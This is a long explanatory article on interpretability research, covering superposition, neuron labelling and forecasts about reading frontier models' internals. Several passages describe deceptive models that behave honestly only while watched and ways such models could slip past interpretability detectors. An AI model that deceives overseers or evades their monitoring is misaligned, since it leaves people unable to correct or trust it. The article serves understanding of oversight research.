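# Predictions that interpretability would soon make frontier AI models legible, and how they fared

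## Why the inside of a neural network is hard to read

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. The field grew out of work on image classifiers and turned to language models around 2021. Between 2020 and 2023 several of its researchers hoped, some more cautiously than others, that people would come to understand the inner workings of even the most capable ("frontier") models. By late 2023 some thought the remaining obstacles were mostly engineering. How those hopes fared depends on what a network contains that people can understand, and on how much of it they must understand for the effort to count as a success.

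A neural network is hard to read partly because engineers write only the program that trains it, and its abilities emerge from the training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms.

### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it produces a probability for every token that could come next. It does this by turning each token into a list of numbers and passing these lists through a stack of layers.

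The smallest working part is the neuron. A neuron takes in numbers from earlier in the network, multiplies each by a number called a weight, which is fixed once training ends, then adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which changes with the network's input. The list of activations at one place in the network is an activation vector, and a vector of n numbers is a point in a space of n dimensions.

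Current language models are transformers. Interpretability researchers still use the description of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector, computes something and adds its result back in. Attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers do the computing. The heads move information from one token's stream to another's, so a name early in a sentence can affect the prediction at its end. The MLP layers contain the neurons and work on each token's stream separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into its prediction.

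The residual stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the neurons' outputs have to share dimensions. By the middle of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

### Why knowing every weight is not enough

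Anyone who has the model's files has every weight and can record every activation on any input, but the meaning of these numbers is missing. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note of June 2022, Chris Olah compared the weights to a compiled computer program, the machine instructions that remain after the programmer's variable names and comments have been removed. The activations correspond to the program's memory while it runs. An instruction such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight of 0.37 between two neurons means that the later neuron's input rises by 0.37 when the earlier neuron's activation rises by one, but this is uninformative until somebody knows what the two neurons represent.

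Testing a model on every possible input can't replace studying its insides, because there are too many inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different prompts of only ten tokens. Olah was optimistic because the weights, though there may be hundreds of billions of them, are a finite description of what the network does on all of these inputs. People do eventually work out large compiled programs by splitting the memory into variables and understanding each one separately. Olah argued that reverse-engineering a network requires splitting up its activations in the same way.

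### Features, circuits and neurons with several meanings

A feature, the counterpart of a variable, is a property of the input, or of the model's own computation, that the network represents. One feature might be that the text is in French. A circuit is a set of features or components, with the connections between them, that together carry out one piece of computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that set out the research programme, describes a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1. In this circuit, a neuron detects cars by combining earlier features for wheels at the bottom of its field of view with features for windows at the top.

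"Feature" is hard to define more precisely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which seems wrong because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second requires a feature to be something people understand, which excludes whatever a protein-folding model may have discovered that biologists have not. The paper leaned towards the third, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with its own neuron, but acknowledged that this was slightly circular. The lack of a firm definition matters in practice because it weakens any claim to have found all of a model's features.

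Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them covers 25 possible connections between those meanings. If each neuron stood for one feature, researchers could label the neurons and then read the weights between them, which would be laborious but straightforward.

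Bereska and Gavves (2024), in their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, list three possible causes of polysemantic neurons. The network may keep its features separate, but along directions that do not line up with individual neurons. Noise during training may push it to spread a feature redundantly over several neurons. Or it may have more features to store than it has neurons, and so overlap them. This last explanation, the superposition hypothesis, would make the network hardest to interpret, because features that merely fail to line up with neurons are still no more numerous than the neurons.

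Describing features as directions assumes what is often called the linear representation hypothesis. On this view, a network represents a feature as a direction in activation space, meaning a particular pattern of proportions across an activation vector. How far the vector extends in that direction gives the strength of the feature, and when several features are present, their vectors add up. There is decent evidence for this. In the best-known case, researchers took the vectors a model had learned for words, subtracted "man" from "king", added "woman", and got a vector close to the one for "queen". The hypothesis also fits the design of neural networks, since a neuron computes a weighted sum and can therefore pick out a feature in one step if the feature is a direction. But the hypothesis is not secure. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a collection of short posts by an interpretability researcher,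 objects that the features a model uses need not form a dictionary for its activations. If that is right, a complete list of directions could describe the vectors well and still miss the quantities the network computes with.

### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows why superposition works. Suppose a network has to keep track of three features, "French", "computer code" and "chess notation", in a layer that holds only two numbers. Each feature gets an arrow of length one, with 120 degrees between any two arrows. French is (1, 0), code is (−0.5, 0.87) and chess is (−0.5, −0.87). The network stores a feature by setting the layer's two numbers to the coordinates of that feature's arrow. To read a feature back, it multiplies each stored number by the matching coordinate of the feature's arrow and adds the two products.

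When only French is present, the layer holds (1, 0). Reading back French correctly gives 1. Reading back code gives 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and chess also gives −0.5, although neither is present. These false readings are the interference. Here both are negative, so a ReLU at the output sets them to zero and the network recovers all three values exactly.

| Features present | Stored pair | Readings (French, code, chess) | After ReLU |
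|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Code | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Chess | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| French and code | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme fails when features occur together. If two are present, each is read at half strength, and if all three are present, they cancel out. The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning absent most of the time. If each of the three appears independently in 5% of inputs, two or more occur together in about 0.7% of inputs. If each appears in half of inputs, two or more occur together half the time, which makes the scheme useless.

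Storing three features in two dimensions also depends on the ReLU. Without it, the two false readings of −0.5 produce a squared error of 0.5 whenever a single feature appears. A network that left out chess and stored the other two features at right angles would do better, with an error of 1 a third of the time, or 0.33 on average. This agrees with the general result, cited by Elhage and colleagues, that purely linear models never benefit from storing more features than they have dimensions.

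Elhage and colleagues' own contribution was to show that networks arrive at such arrangements through ordinary training. They trained very small networks to compress a list of artificial features x into fewer dimensions and then recover it, using the formula x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where each column of the weight matrix W is one feature's arrow and b is a list of adjustable offsets. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the outcome depended on sparsity, meaning how often the features were absent. When all the features were always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon overlap by about +0.31, which a ReLU does not remove, so the trained networks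 used a slightly negative offset that reduces small positive readings to zero.

In larger versions, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the arrows formed triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. Other small networks computed with features as well as storing them. One with 40 neurons learned to compute the absolute values of more than 40 features, although the clean method uses two neurons per feature and would have covered only 20.

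The paper calls it "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real language models. The experimenters knew what the features were because they had made them up. They suspected that the tidy geometry was partly an accident of the set-up, but thought superposition itself was more likely to generalise. *Zoom In* supports that view, having already reported something similar in InceptionV1. One layer after the car neuron, the network spreads its car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Large models also have far more room than the toy ones for this kind of packing, because the number of nearly perpendicular arrows that fit into a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions.

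Researchers therefore can't read a network's features off its neurons or any other fixed set of axes. They also can't find the directions one by one and subtract each in turn. In the example above, subtracting the French direction leaves code and chess as two ends of the same line. Undoing superposition requires finding all the overlapping directions together. Researchers later used sparse autoencoders for this, a kind of second network that learns a large dictionary of directions.

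### Three degrees of legibility

Researchers who predicted that models would become legible did not all mean the same thing. The modest version is that people can correctly label some of a network's parts, such as a direction that stands for French or a circuit that detects cars. A much stronger version is that they can explain most of the computation. Bereska and Gavves describe the field's ambition in roughly these terms, as a complete specification of what a network computes, potentially as explicit as pseudocode (a program written for human readers). The most demanding version is that people know enough to rule out hidden behaviour, so they can say that the model has no mechanism for a particular harmful act.

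Hubinger (2022), in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, drew a related distinction between best-case and worst-case transparency and ranked eight levels of difficulty, the hardest being worst-case transparency for deceptive models. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding more loosely, as knowledge of a network's mechanisms that lets people either predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or accomplish some other practical goal. A few good labels could be enough to meet the second condition.

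Explaining most of what a model does can still leave researchers far from ruling out rare behavior. Bushnaq offers a thought experiment about GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. If 95% of its circuits were destroyed, the remaining 5% might still get many of the most common next-token predictions roughly right. An explanation that accounts for nearly all of a model's everyday output could therefore leave out nearly all of its machinery, including parts that are used only once a year.

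Safety researchers still wanted the most demanding version because testing has limits. A model that does its task honestly and a model that only acts honest while people are watching can give the same answers on every test. If the difference can be detected before the harm occurs, it can only be detected in the computation. Developers also keep discovering abilities in models that finished training long ago, so a list of known dangers to test for is bound to be incomplete. Elhage and colleagues argued in the toy-model paper that an inventory of every feature in a model would help with both problems, and that superposition is the obstacle to making one.

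They did not expect such an inventory to show that a model has no feature for deception, since any model that can follow a spy novel needs one. The useful claim would be narrower, that no feature connected with deceiving people takes part in certain circuits, such as those that determine what the model tells its user. To support that claim, researchers need a full list of features, because any feature they missed might take part in those circuits. The list must also hold on inputs unlike any they have tried.

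## What interpretability researchers predicted from 2020 to 2023

The predictions began in March 2020 with *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI. They wrote that they had "only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model", but they made three claims about neural networks in general. They claimed that features are a network's fundamental units and correspond to directions in activation space, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different models that learn different tasks, which they called universality. They also wrote that features and circuits "can be rigorously studied and understood", and the later forecasts build on that belief.

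Olah and colleagues called their claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues saw value in stating the strong version of an idea even if it might turn out to be as wrong as Schwann's third claim.

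They were more confident in some claims than in others. After thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they believed that people can usually make sense of a neuron or, failing that, of some other direction. They proposed that somebody who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change after an edit to its weights. They called their evidence for universality "anecdotal". They had seen a couple of simple detectors, such as one for curves, in several image classifiers, and they suspected that the pattern would hold. If it did not, they thought the programme could continue, but researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

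They said much less about whole models. They acknowledged that a claim about a circuit covers far less than a claim about a model's behaviour, and hoped that "with sufficient effort" people could break the large claims down into small ones. They did not estimate how much effort that would take. Polysemantic neurons were another obstacle, which they hoped to overcome either by "unfolding" a network until every feature had its own neuron, or by training networks that never mix features. The only thing in the essay that resembles a timetable is their remark that microscopes languished for about fifty years until Robert Hooke drew what he saw through one.

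### Olah's case for scaling up

By 2021 Chris Olah had left OpenAI to help start Anthropic, a safety-focused AI company. That year he gave his first long interview, the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, which contains the clearest early argument that the circuits approach could scale to large models. He said the largest circuit anybody had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. The models were therefore several million times larger. "Despite that, I am optimistic," he added.

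Olah gave several reasons. Weak models seem to tangle many things together because they lack the capacity to form good concepts, so features might become crisper as models improve. Networks also contain repeated structures. A vision model may have the same curve detector in many rotated copies, and a researcher who understands one copy and its connections understands them all. This had made the work on curve circuits fifty times smaller. Olah also expected to find structures larger than circuits, comparable to tissues or organs in a body. A safety researcher could then closely study the region that handles social reasoning, for example, without having to study fruit recognition. Finally, society could hire more people, and he did not think it crazy to imagine a thousand of them auditing important systems.

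Olah took the fifty-fold saving as a sign that the attempt was "not completely a fool's errand", but it closes fewer than two of the more than six factors of ten in the gap he was describing. The saving also came from curve detection, where the copies are rotated versions of one another, and it is not obvious what the equivalent of rotation would be in a language model. His other reasons for optimism were hopes about what researchers would find later. He was less keen on having AI systems do the interpreting. He thought the ideas for doing so were immature and that combining them with the equally immature study of circuits would multiply the ways to fail, though he regarded it as a good fallback.

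In the best case Olah described, people would understand everything that goes on inside a transformative AI system and could be confident that nothing in it is unsafe. He would also settle for less. If full understanding proved too hard, people might understand a slice of the system, such as whether it is being manipulative at a given moment. If even that failed, they might look inside and catch problems "with some probability". This would still give developers an occasional second chance and give society some idea of how common the problems are, so a method could fall far short of the best case and be useful. In 2021 even these lesser goals had mostly not been achieved. Olah knew of cases in which interpretability had turned up something worrying, but he did not know of any that had led somebody to fix the system.

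The hope spread beyond interpretability researchers. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called the approach "digital neuroscience" and suggested it might let people read an AI's aims from its internals instead of guessing them from its behaviour.

### Anthropic's bet

In March 2023, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* presented this hope as part of the company's strategy and described mechanistic interpretability as "a big, risky bet". The company hoped the work might "eventually" allow something like a code review, in which auditors read through a model and either find what is unsafe or "provide strong guarantees of safety".

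Anthropic bet on interpretability because a model might act honest only while people are watching. It expected that, if its other safety methods worked as planned, even very hard tests would not rule this out. Telling such models from safe ones seemed "nearly impossible with other approaches, but merely very difficult with interpretability". The value of the bet also depended on how hard safety turned out to be. If existing training methods were nearly sufficient, interpretability would matter less, and if the problem had no solution, only a warning would help. Anthropic thought success at interpretability was its best bet for the harder intermediate cases.

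Anthropic called interpretability a very difficult problem, but "not as impossible as it might seem". As evidence, it said members of its team had found understandable circuits in vision models, extended the approach to small language models, and discovered a mechanism behind a significant part of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. It also cited a better understanding of how networks memorise. None of this work explained a whole model, let alone a large one, and Anthropic promised to change direction if other work looked more promising.

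Anthropic set no date for the code review. But it thought that AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution could arrive "perhaps in the coming decade", which implies a rough deadline, since an audit method that arrives after the dangerous models cannot prevent what they do.

Two months later, *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) collected the longer-term hopes from earlier papers. Olah warned that everything in the note was "extremely speculative and uncertain", and that its most ambitious direction had "a significant chance of not working". That direction was to support claims about the worst case, such as "a model will never lie", whereas machine learning usually deals in averages. Olah thought there "might be a path" to such claims if researchers could "solve both superposition and scalability", which were both still unsolved.

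Olah now had a somewhat better answer to what could organize features in language models, as rotation does in vision models, so that interpretability could scale. Features seem to come in families. Earlier work at Anthropic had found neurons that respond to a particular token in a particular language, and these neurons form a grid of tokens by languages. Olah hoped that millions of features would have a structure that let people understand them, just as people can understand a huge database without reading every entry. He admitted that most of his examples still came from vision models and blamed superposition for hiding similar structure in language models.

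He had also become more open to automating interpretability since 2021. Other researchers had by then published a proof of concept, and he saw "a significant chance" that using AI to interpret AI would become very important. He still preferred explanations that humans can follow, and he worried about trusting an AI auditor, which might fail in the same ways as the model it audits. But he thought it quite possible that human analysis would not be enough.

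The best-known forecast came from Anthropic in October 2023. It had used dictionary learning to split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, which human raters found much easier to interpret than the neurons. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that for the first time it felt that "the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models is engineering rather than science".

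Anthropic's claim that engineering was the next obstacle to interpreting large models is bolder than anything in *Interpretability Dreams*, though it is weaker than many readers may assume. Anthropic didn't say that engineering was the last obstacle, or how much of a large model people would understand once the engineers had finished. "Interpreting" could mean labelling some parts or explaining most of the computation. Anthropic also described frontier models as "substantially more complicated" than the one it had studied, and hoped only that the work would "eventually" let it monitor and steer models from the inside. The claim can still be tested. If only engineering remains, the same method with more computing power and better software should find readable features in a large model, and the unexplained part should shrink as the dictionary of features grows. If much of the model stays unexplained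 no matter how much computing power and engineering go into it, then some of the obstacle was scientific.

### What the doubters expected

In February 2023, before Anthropic announced its bet, Stephen Casper (2023), a doctoral student at MIT, wrote that interpretability research "is not very productive and may be on course to stay this way". The claim appeared in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*, the first of twelve parts, and Casper admitted that he had phrased it as bait. He thought that developers badly need ways to examine a model beyond test sets, which can miss bad solutions such as deception and can even reward them. But he saw a "significant gap" between interpretability research, on which one dataset already listed 5,199 papers, and anything an engineer could use. If researchers wanted to help align highly intelligent systems, he asked, why were their tools not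 already more helpful on real problems?

Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at the safety organisation Redwood Research, replied under the post that the missing tools would be no cause for alarm if researchers had a clear plan that still lacked some components. He worried more that people were working from a rough feeling that this sort of work had to be helpful. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, suggested that the missing component was a way to deal with superposition. If superposition was the main obstacle to useful tools, they should have followed the October 2023 result, which removed it, at least in a small model. Casper's forecast would stand if superposition was only one obstacle among many.

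Casper also favoured tests with a known answer. In May 2023 Daniel Filan (2023) interviewed him for a podcast about a benchmark Casper had helped develop. The benchmark measures whether interpretability tools can find a "Trojan horse", a hidden behaviour planted in a network. Because the experimenter knows what was planted, researchers cannot pass the test with an explanation that is merely plausible.

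In August, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) made the broadest attack in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, arguing that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. He taught at AI safety bootcamps and regretted having steered too many students into the field. He called auditing a model for deception with interpretability "out of reach". He also called enumerative safety, its supporters' name for the plan to list all of a model's features and check for dangerous ones, "doomed from the start". He warned that he had chosen to make his claims too strong rather than hedge each one.

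Segerie's main argument against the list was that no single feature makes a model dangerous. A feature for guns may mean that the model is dangerous, or only that it can recognise a gun. The abilities that worry people, such as hacking or a model's awareness of its own situation, consist of many harmless pieces. For example, a model aware of its situation knows the date and where it is, and removing that knowledge would make the model less useful. He added that researchers had already automatically labelled the neurons of vision models without making those models noticeably safer.

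The gun example works as an objection to a simple search for bad features. It works less well against the narrower version in the toy-model paper, which concerns only the features that take part in certain circuits, though Segerie knew of this version and found it no more convincing. Still, his objection shows that a list of features would not be enough and the plan also depends on tracing how the features interact.

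On deception, he relied partly on Hubinger's eight levels of transparency. By his reading, only the top two would help against a deceptive model, and the field had reached level two and already had negative results at level four. He also adopted Hubinger's argument that an inspector could read a deceptive model's current thoughts perfectly and find nothing wrong. The model need not be thinking about deception during the inspection, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. It may behave well because that is a good general strategy while people are watching, and form a harmful plan only when an opportunity comes.

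Another of his objections came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk. If developers train a model until a working detector no longer finds bad thoughts, the model may have stopped having them, or it may have them in a form the detector misses.

Segerie also said that if Google DeepMind announced that it had found deception in a GPT-like model, it would far more likely have found it with "regular prompting" than with interpretability alone. He thought that the first AI systems near human level would do much of their reasoning in written English, which developers could monitor. He put the chance of this at about 60%, while Fabien Roger, who had proposed the hypothesis, put it at 20%. Few others on either side of the argument gave numbers.

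Replying to Segerie's post, Richard Ngo wrote "Strong disagree" and argued that people cannot list the uses of a scientific breakthrough before it happens. He said Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical benefits. Segerie thought this argument would justify any research programme and asked for arguments specific to interpretability. Hubinger agreed that catching deception with interpretability was hard but thought the alternatives were harder, because a model need not write its deception down where a monitor can read it. A Google DeepMind researcher had a more modest aim, and saw the company's interpretability work mainly as a bet on giving safety researchers new tools to build on.

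The most useful reply for later checking came from a commenter who called mechanistic interpretability "very far from ambitious success". When researchers replaced part of a model with their explanation of it, the commenter wrote, the result typically performed worse than a much smaller model, even though they had picked the easiest parts to explain. The work on curve detectors explained about half of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The commenter thought this was probably well under a tenth of what there was to explain, because each further improvement in loss takes more machinery than the last. Decent results on randomly chosen parts would have changed the commenter's mind, even if they took enormous labour.

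Yudkowsky, who was doubtful, opened a market on Manifold, a site where people trade on the outcomes of questions. He asked whether, by the end of 2026, we would "have transparency into any useful internal pattern" in a language model, on the condition that AI researchers and cognitive scientists of 2006 would not have recognised the pattern. He chose 2006 because it came before the rise of deep learning. Researchers had located a model's belief that the Eiffel Tower is in France and changed it to Rome, but he said this would not count because programmers were writing such facts into computers decades ago. Nor would a map of spatial coordinates inside the model, or any standard statistical method that the model had rediscovered. He wanted to know whether anybody would understand some part of what lets language models do things that older programs could not, such as talk like a person.

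The market's probability for this was 26% in May 2026. That is weak evidence about legibility in general, because Yudkowsky decides the outcome by his own judgment and the question is about novelty. If researchers labeled every feature of a frontier model and all of them stood for things like French text or legal language, the answer would still be no.

### Five claims to check

The market is the only one of these forecasts with a deadline. Olah, Casper and Segerie gave no dates, and Anthropic wrote "eventually" of both its code review and its plan to monitor models from the inside. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, did not set a dated goal until 2025, when he said interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The earlier hopes therefore can't be judged by whether they were met on time, but published measurements can still show how far researchers got if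 those hopes are broken into claims that a measurement could contradict.

| Claim | Who hoped for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People can read the units | Olah and colleagues, of neurons or other directions | Labels that fail to predict when a randomly chosen unit activates |
| The method scales | Olah, in the 80,000 Hours interview; Anthropic in October 2023 | Cost that grows out of reach, or results that get worse, as models grow |
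| It covers nearly the whole model | Olah, as a condition for strong safety claims | A large part of the model that stays unexplained however big the dictionary |
| People can trace circuits | Olah and colleagues | Edits whose effects the explanation did not predict, or tracing that works on only a few inputs |
| The result serves safety in time | Anthropic in March 2023 | Simpler methods that find the same problems sooner, or tools that arrive after the models they should check |

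Universality is missing from the table because Olah and colleagues thought that the programme could survive without it.

Some of these claims could be true while others were false. Olah's lowest rung, catching some problems some of the time, requires readable units and a method that works on large models, but not near-complete coverage. A guarantee that a model has no hidden harmful behaviour requires all of these. Segerie could have accepted every label that Anthropic published in October 2023 and still believed that safety researchers would get more from prompting.

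Olah said his most ambitious hope had "a significant chance of not working", so its failure would not show that he had misjudged the odds. The October 2023 statement is hedged only with "we feel" and specifies the kind of obstacle researchers should meet next, so evidence from larger models can contradict it more directly than it can contradict anything else the optimists wrote in these years.

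## Reading single neurons

Interpretability researchers began by trying to find out what each neuron in a network stands for and write it down, which would be the simplest way to make the network legible. Around 2023 most of them switched to learned dictionaries of directions, and in late 2026 some returned to single neurons.

### Curve detectors and a neuron for cats and cars

In 2020 Olah and colleagues explained how they check a claim about a neuron, with the curve detectors in InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image classifier, as their example. Each of these neurons responds to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

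To check what a neuron detects, the researchers first looked at the photographs that make it fire most strongly. For a curve detector, these reliably show curves at the expected angle, while photographs that make it fire moderately show poorer curves or slightly rotated ones. Because photographs contain many things besides curves, the researchers also had a program adjust an image until the neuron fired as strongly as possible. Everything in the resulting image was there because it raised the activation, and the image showed curves. They then drew artificial curves and varied the angle, curvature and background. The neuron fired only near the expected angle, and straight lines and sharp corners had little effect on it. When they rotated a photograph that excited one curve detector, that neuron gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started firing.

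These tests show when a neuron fires. To see why, Olah and colleagues read the weights. The curve detectors get most of their input from simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers. A 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each position in the image patch, connects an early curve detector to a later one. If the two have similar orientations, the positive weights lie along an arc, surrounded by weights that are negative or near zero. The later neuron therefore adds up signs of short curve segments at each point along its own curve, and early detectors with the opposite orientation reduce its activation. The neurons that use the curve detectors also make sense, since they respond to circles, spirals and other things made of curves. The researchers then set every weight by hand to follow this pattern, and the result behaved much like the original.

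Even with this evidence, Olah and colleagues could not rule out that the neurons also responded to some rare second stimulus, and they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. Some of the tests also take more work for more abstract neurons. To make artificial images for a neuron that detects dog heads, for example, researchers have to render a 3D model of a dog from different angles.

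Polysemantic neurons such as 4e:55, which responds to cats and cars, caused the most trouble. The images the program generated for it contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron detects these things separately rather than detecting "some subtle shared feature". Other researchers have since found odder mixtures. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several from ResNet50, another image classifier. One neuron fires for lipstick and wild boars, and another for hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers.

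### GPT-4 as the reader

Olah and colleagues planned a whole article on the curve detectors alone. GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons, and nobody could read them all with that much care. In 2023 Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI gave the job to GPT-4, which was then the company's strongest model. Their method had four steps:

1. A program runs a large amount of text through GPT-2 XL and keeps the excerpts on which the chosen neuron fires most strongly.
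2. GPT-4 receives some of these excerpts, with the neuron's activation next to each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
3. A second copy of GPT-4 receives the explanation and some new excerpts without the activations. For each token, it predicts how strongly a neuron that fits the explanation would fire.
4. The program measures the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the explanation's score. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly as the neuron does, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

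The strength of this method is that it gives a plausible explanation no credit unless the explanation predicts something. If a neuron fires equally strongly on two rare kinds of word and the explanation mentions only one, the score is only about 0.7, even if the predictions are otherwise perfect. That score corresponds to explaining half of the variation in the neuron's activations.

About 1.7% of the neurons, some 5,200, had explanations that scored above 0.7. Some of the rest may also have been readable. A low score may come from a neuron with many meanings, but GPT-4 may also have explained a simple neuron badly, or the second copy may have guessed the strengths badly. The experiment could not easily separate these causes.

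The low yield was one of several reasons researchers moved away from neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists the others. The explanation of a neuron could change with the dataset used to find the inputs that activated it most. Representations seemed to change from one layer to the next, which made it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Some computations, such as recalling a fact, seemed to involve many neurons at once. Evidence from image models also suggested that neurons are the wrong unit of analysis. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. The principal components gave a more complete and more interpretable account of the network.

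### Cammarata changes his mind

Cammarata had also helped write *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay that presented the cat-and-car neuron. On 15 October 2026, while working at the interpretability company Goodfire, he said that he and much of the field had misread the evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that a network's own neurons are legible building blocks, so researchers can study them directly without first training a second network to untangle them. He calls this a working hypothesis.

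Cammarata began with neuron 4e:55. He looked again at the pictures that excite it for a single shared feature, and saw a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also fires for fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. It does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and round shapes inhibit it. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata said he had spotted the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model. On 30 October he revised the essay to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

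The new reading is better than the old one because it covers flames and pool tables and explains why the neuron responds to one kind of animal face and not another. It is less clear how it covers the cat legs in the 2020 description. People are also good at finding a common theme in almost any set of pictures, probably even lipstick and wild boars, so a theme is worth more if it predicts how the neuron will respond to pictures that nobody has looked at yet. The artificial images of 2020 are a suitable test, since a researcher can draw plain V shapes with no cat or car in them.

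Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, although each step reasonably extended the previous one. Another neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on web addresses in an encoding that scrambles their letters. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words.

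Under superposition, a network overlaps unrelated features when it runs out of neurons, so smaller networks should contain more arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that they were broadly legible at every size. Smaller versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. He also added architectural changes that engineers had adopted since the original model to help deep layers learn. Almost no neurons in the original model's last layer had been interpretable. With the changes, and with the same size and training data, he judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

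Cammarata also withdrew the best-known example of superposition in a real network, the InceptionV1 circuit in which a car feature spreads over neurons that mostly detect dogs. He and Olah had found it in 2019 and assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from the combination. He now says that nothing does. He never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

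If he is right about these cases, one of the main arguments for superposition becomes weaker, but superposition itself may survive. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a research note on the Alignment Forum, points out that neurons can have several meanings without superposition. Conversely, even if every neuron in a transformer had exactly one meaning, the neurons' outputs would still overlap in the much smaller residual stream, and later layers would have to handle the interference. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats superposition as a hypothesis that nobody has established for large language models.

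### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata's figures for language models drew the most attention.

| Model and year of audit | What the auditors judged | Condition for passing | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | Predictions from the explanation correlate with real activations above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
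| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

Qwen3-32B is an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Of its remaining poles, Cammarata estimates that about 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2–4%. He calls these audits preliminary.

A pole is one end of a neuron's range. In GPT-2, a neuron's output is almost always positive or close to zero. In newer models such as Qwen3, each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs. It passes the first sum, which acts as a gate, through a function similar to ReLU, then multiplies the result by the second sum. The second sum can be negative, so the neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron multiplies its own fixed vector by this activation and adds the product to the residual stream. A positive activation therefore adds the vector and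 a negative one subtracts it, so the two poles can do different jobs and need separate descriptions.

Counting poles makes a model look cleaner than counting neurons, because a neuron with one job at its positive pole and another at its negative pole counts as two clean poles. If the two poles were independent, 90% clean poles would mean that about 81% of neurons had a single job at each pole, and even those neurons could have two jobs in total.

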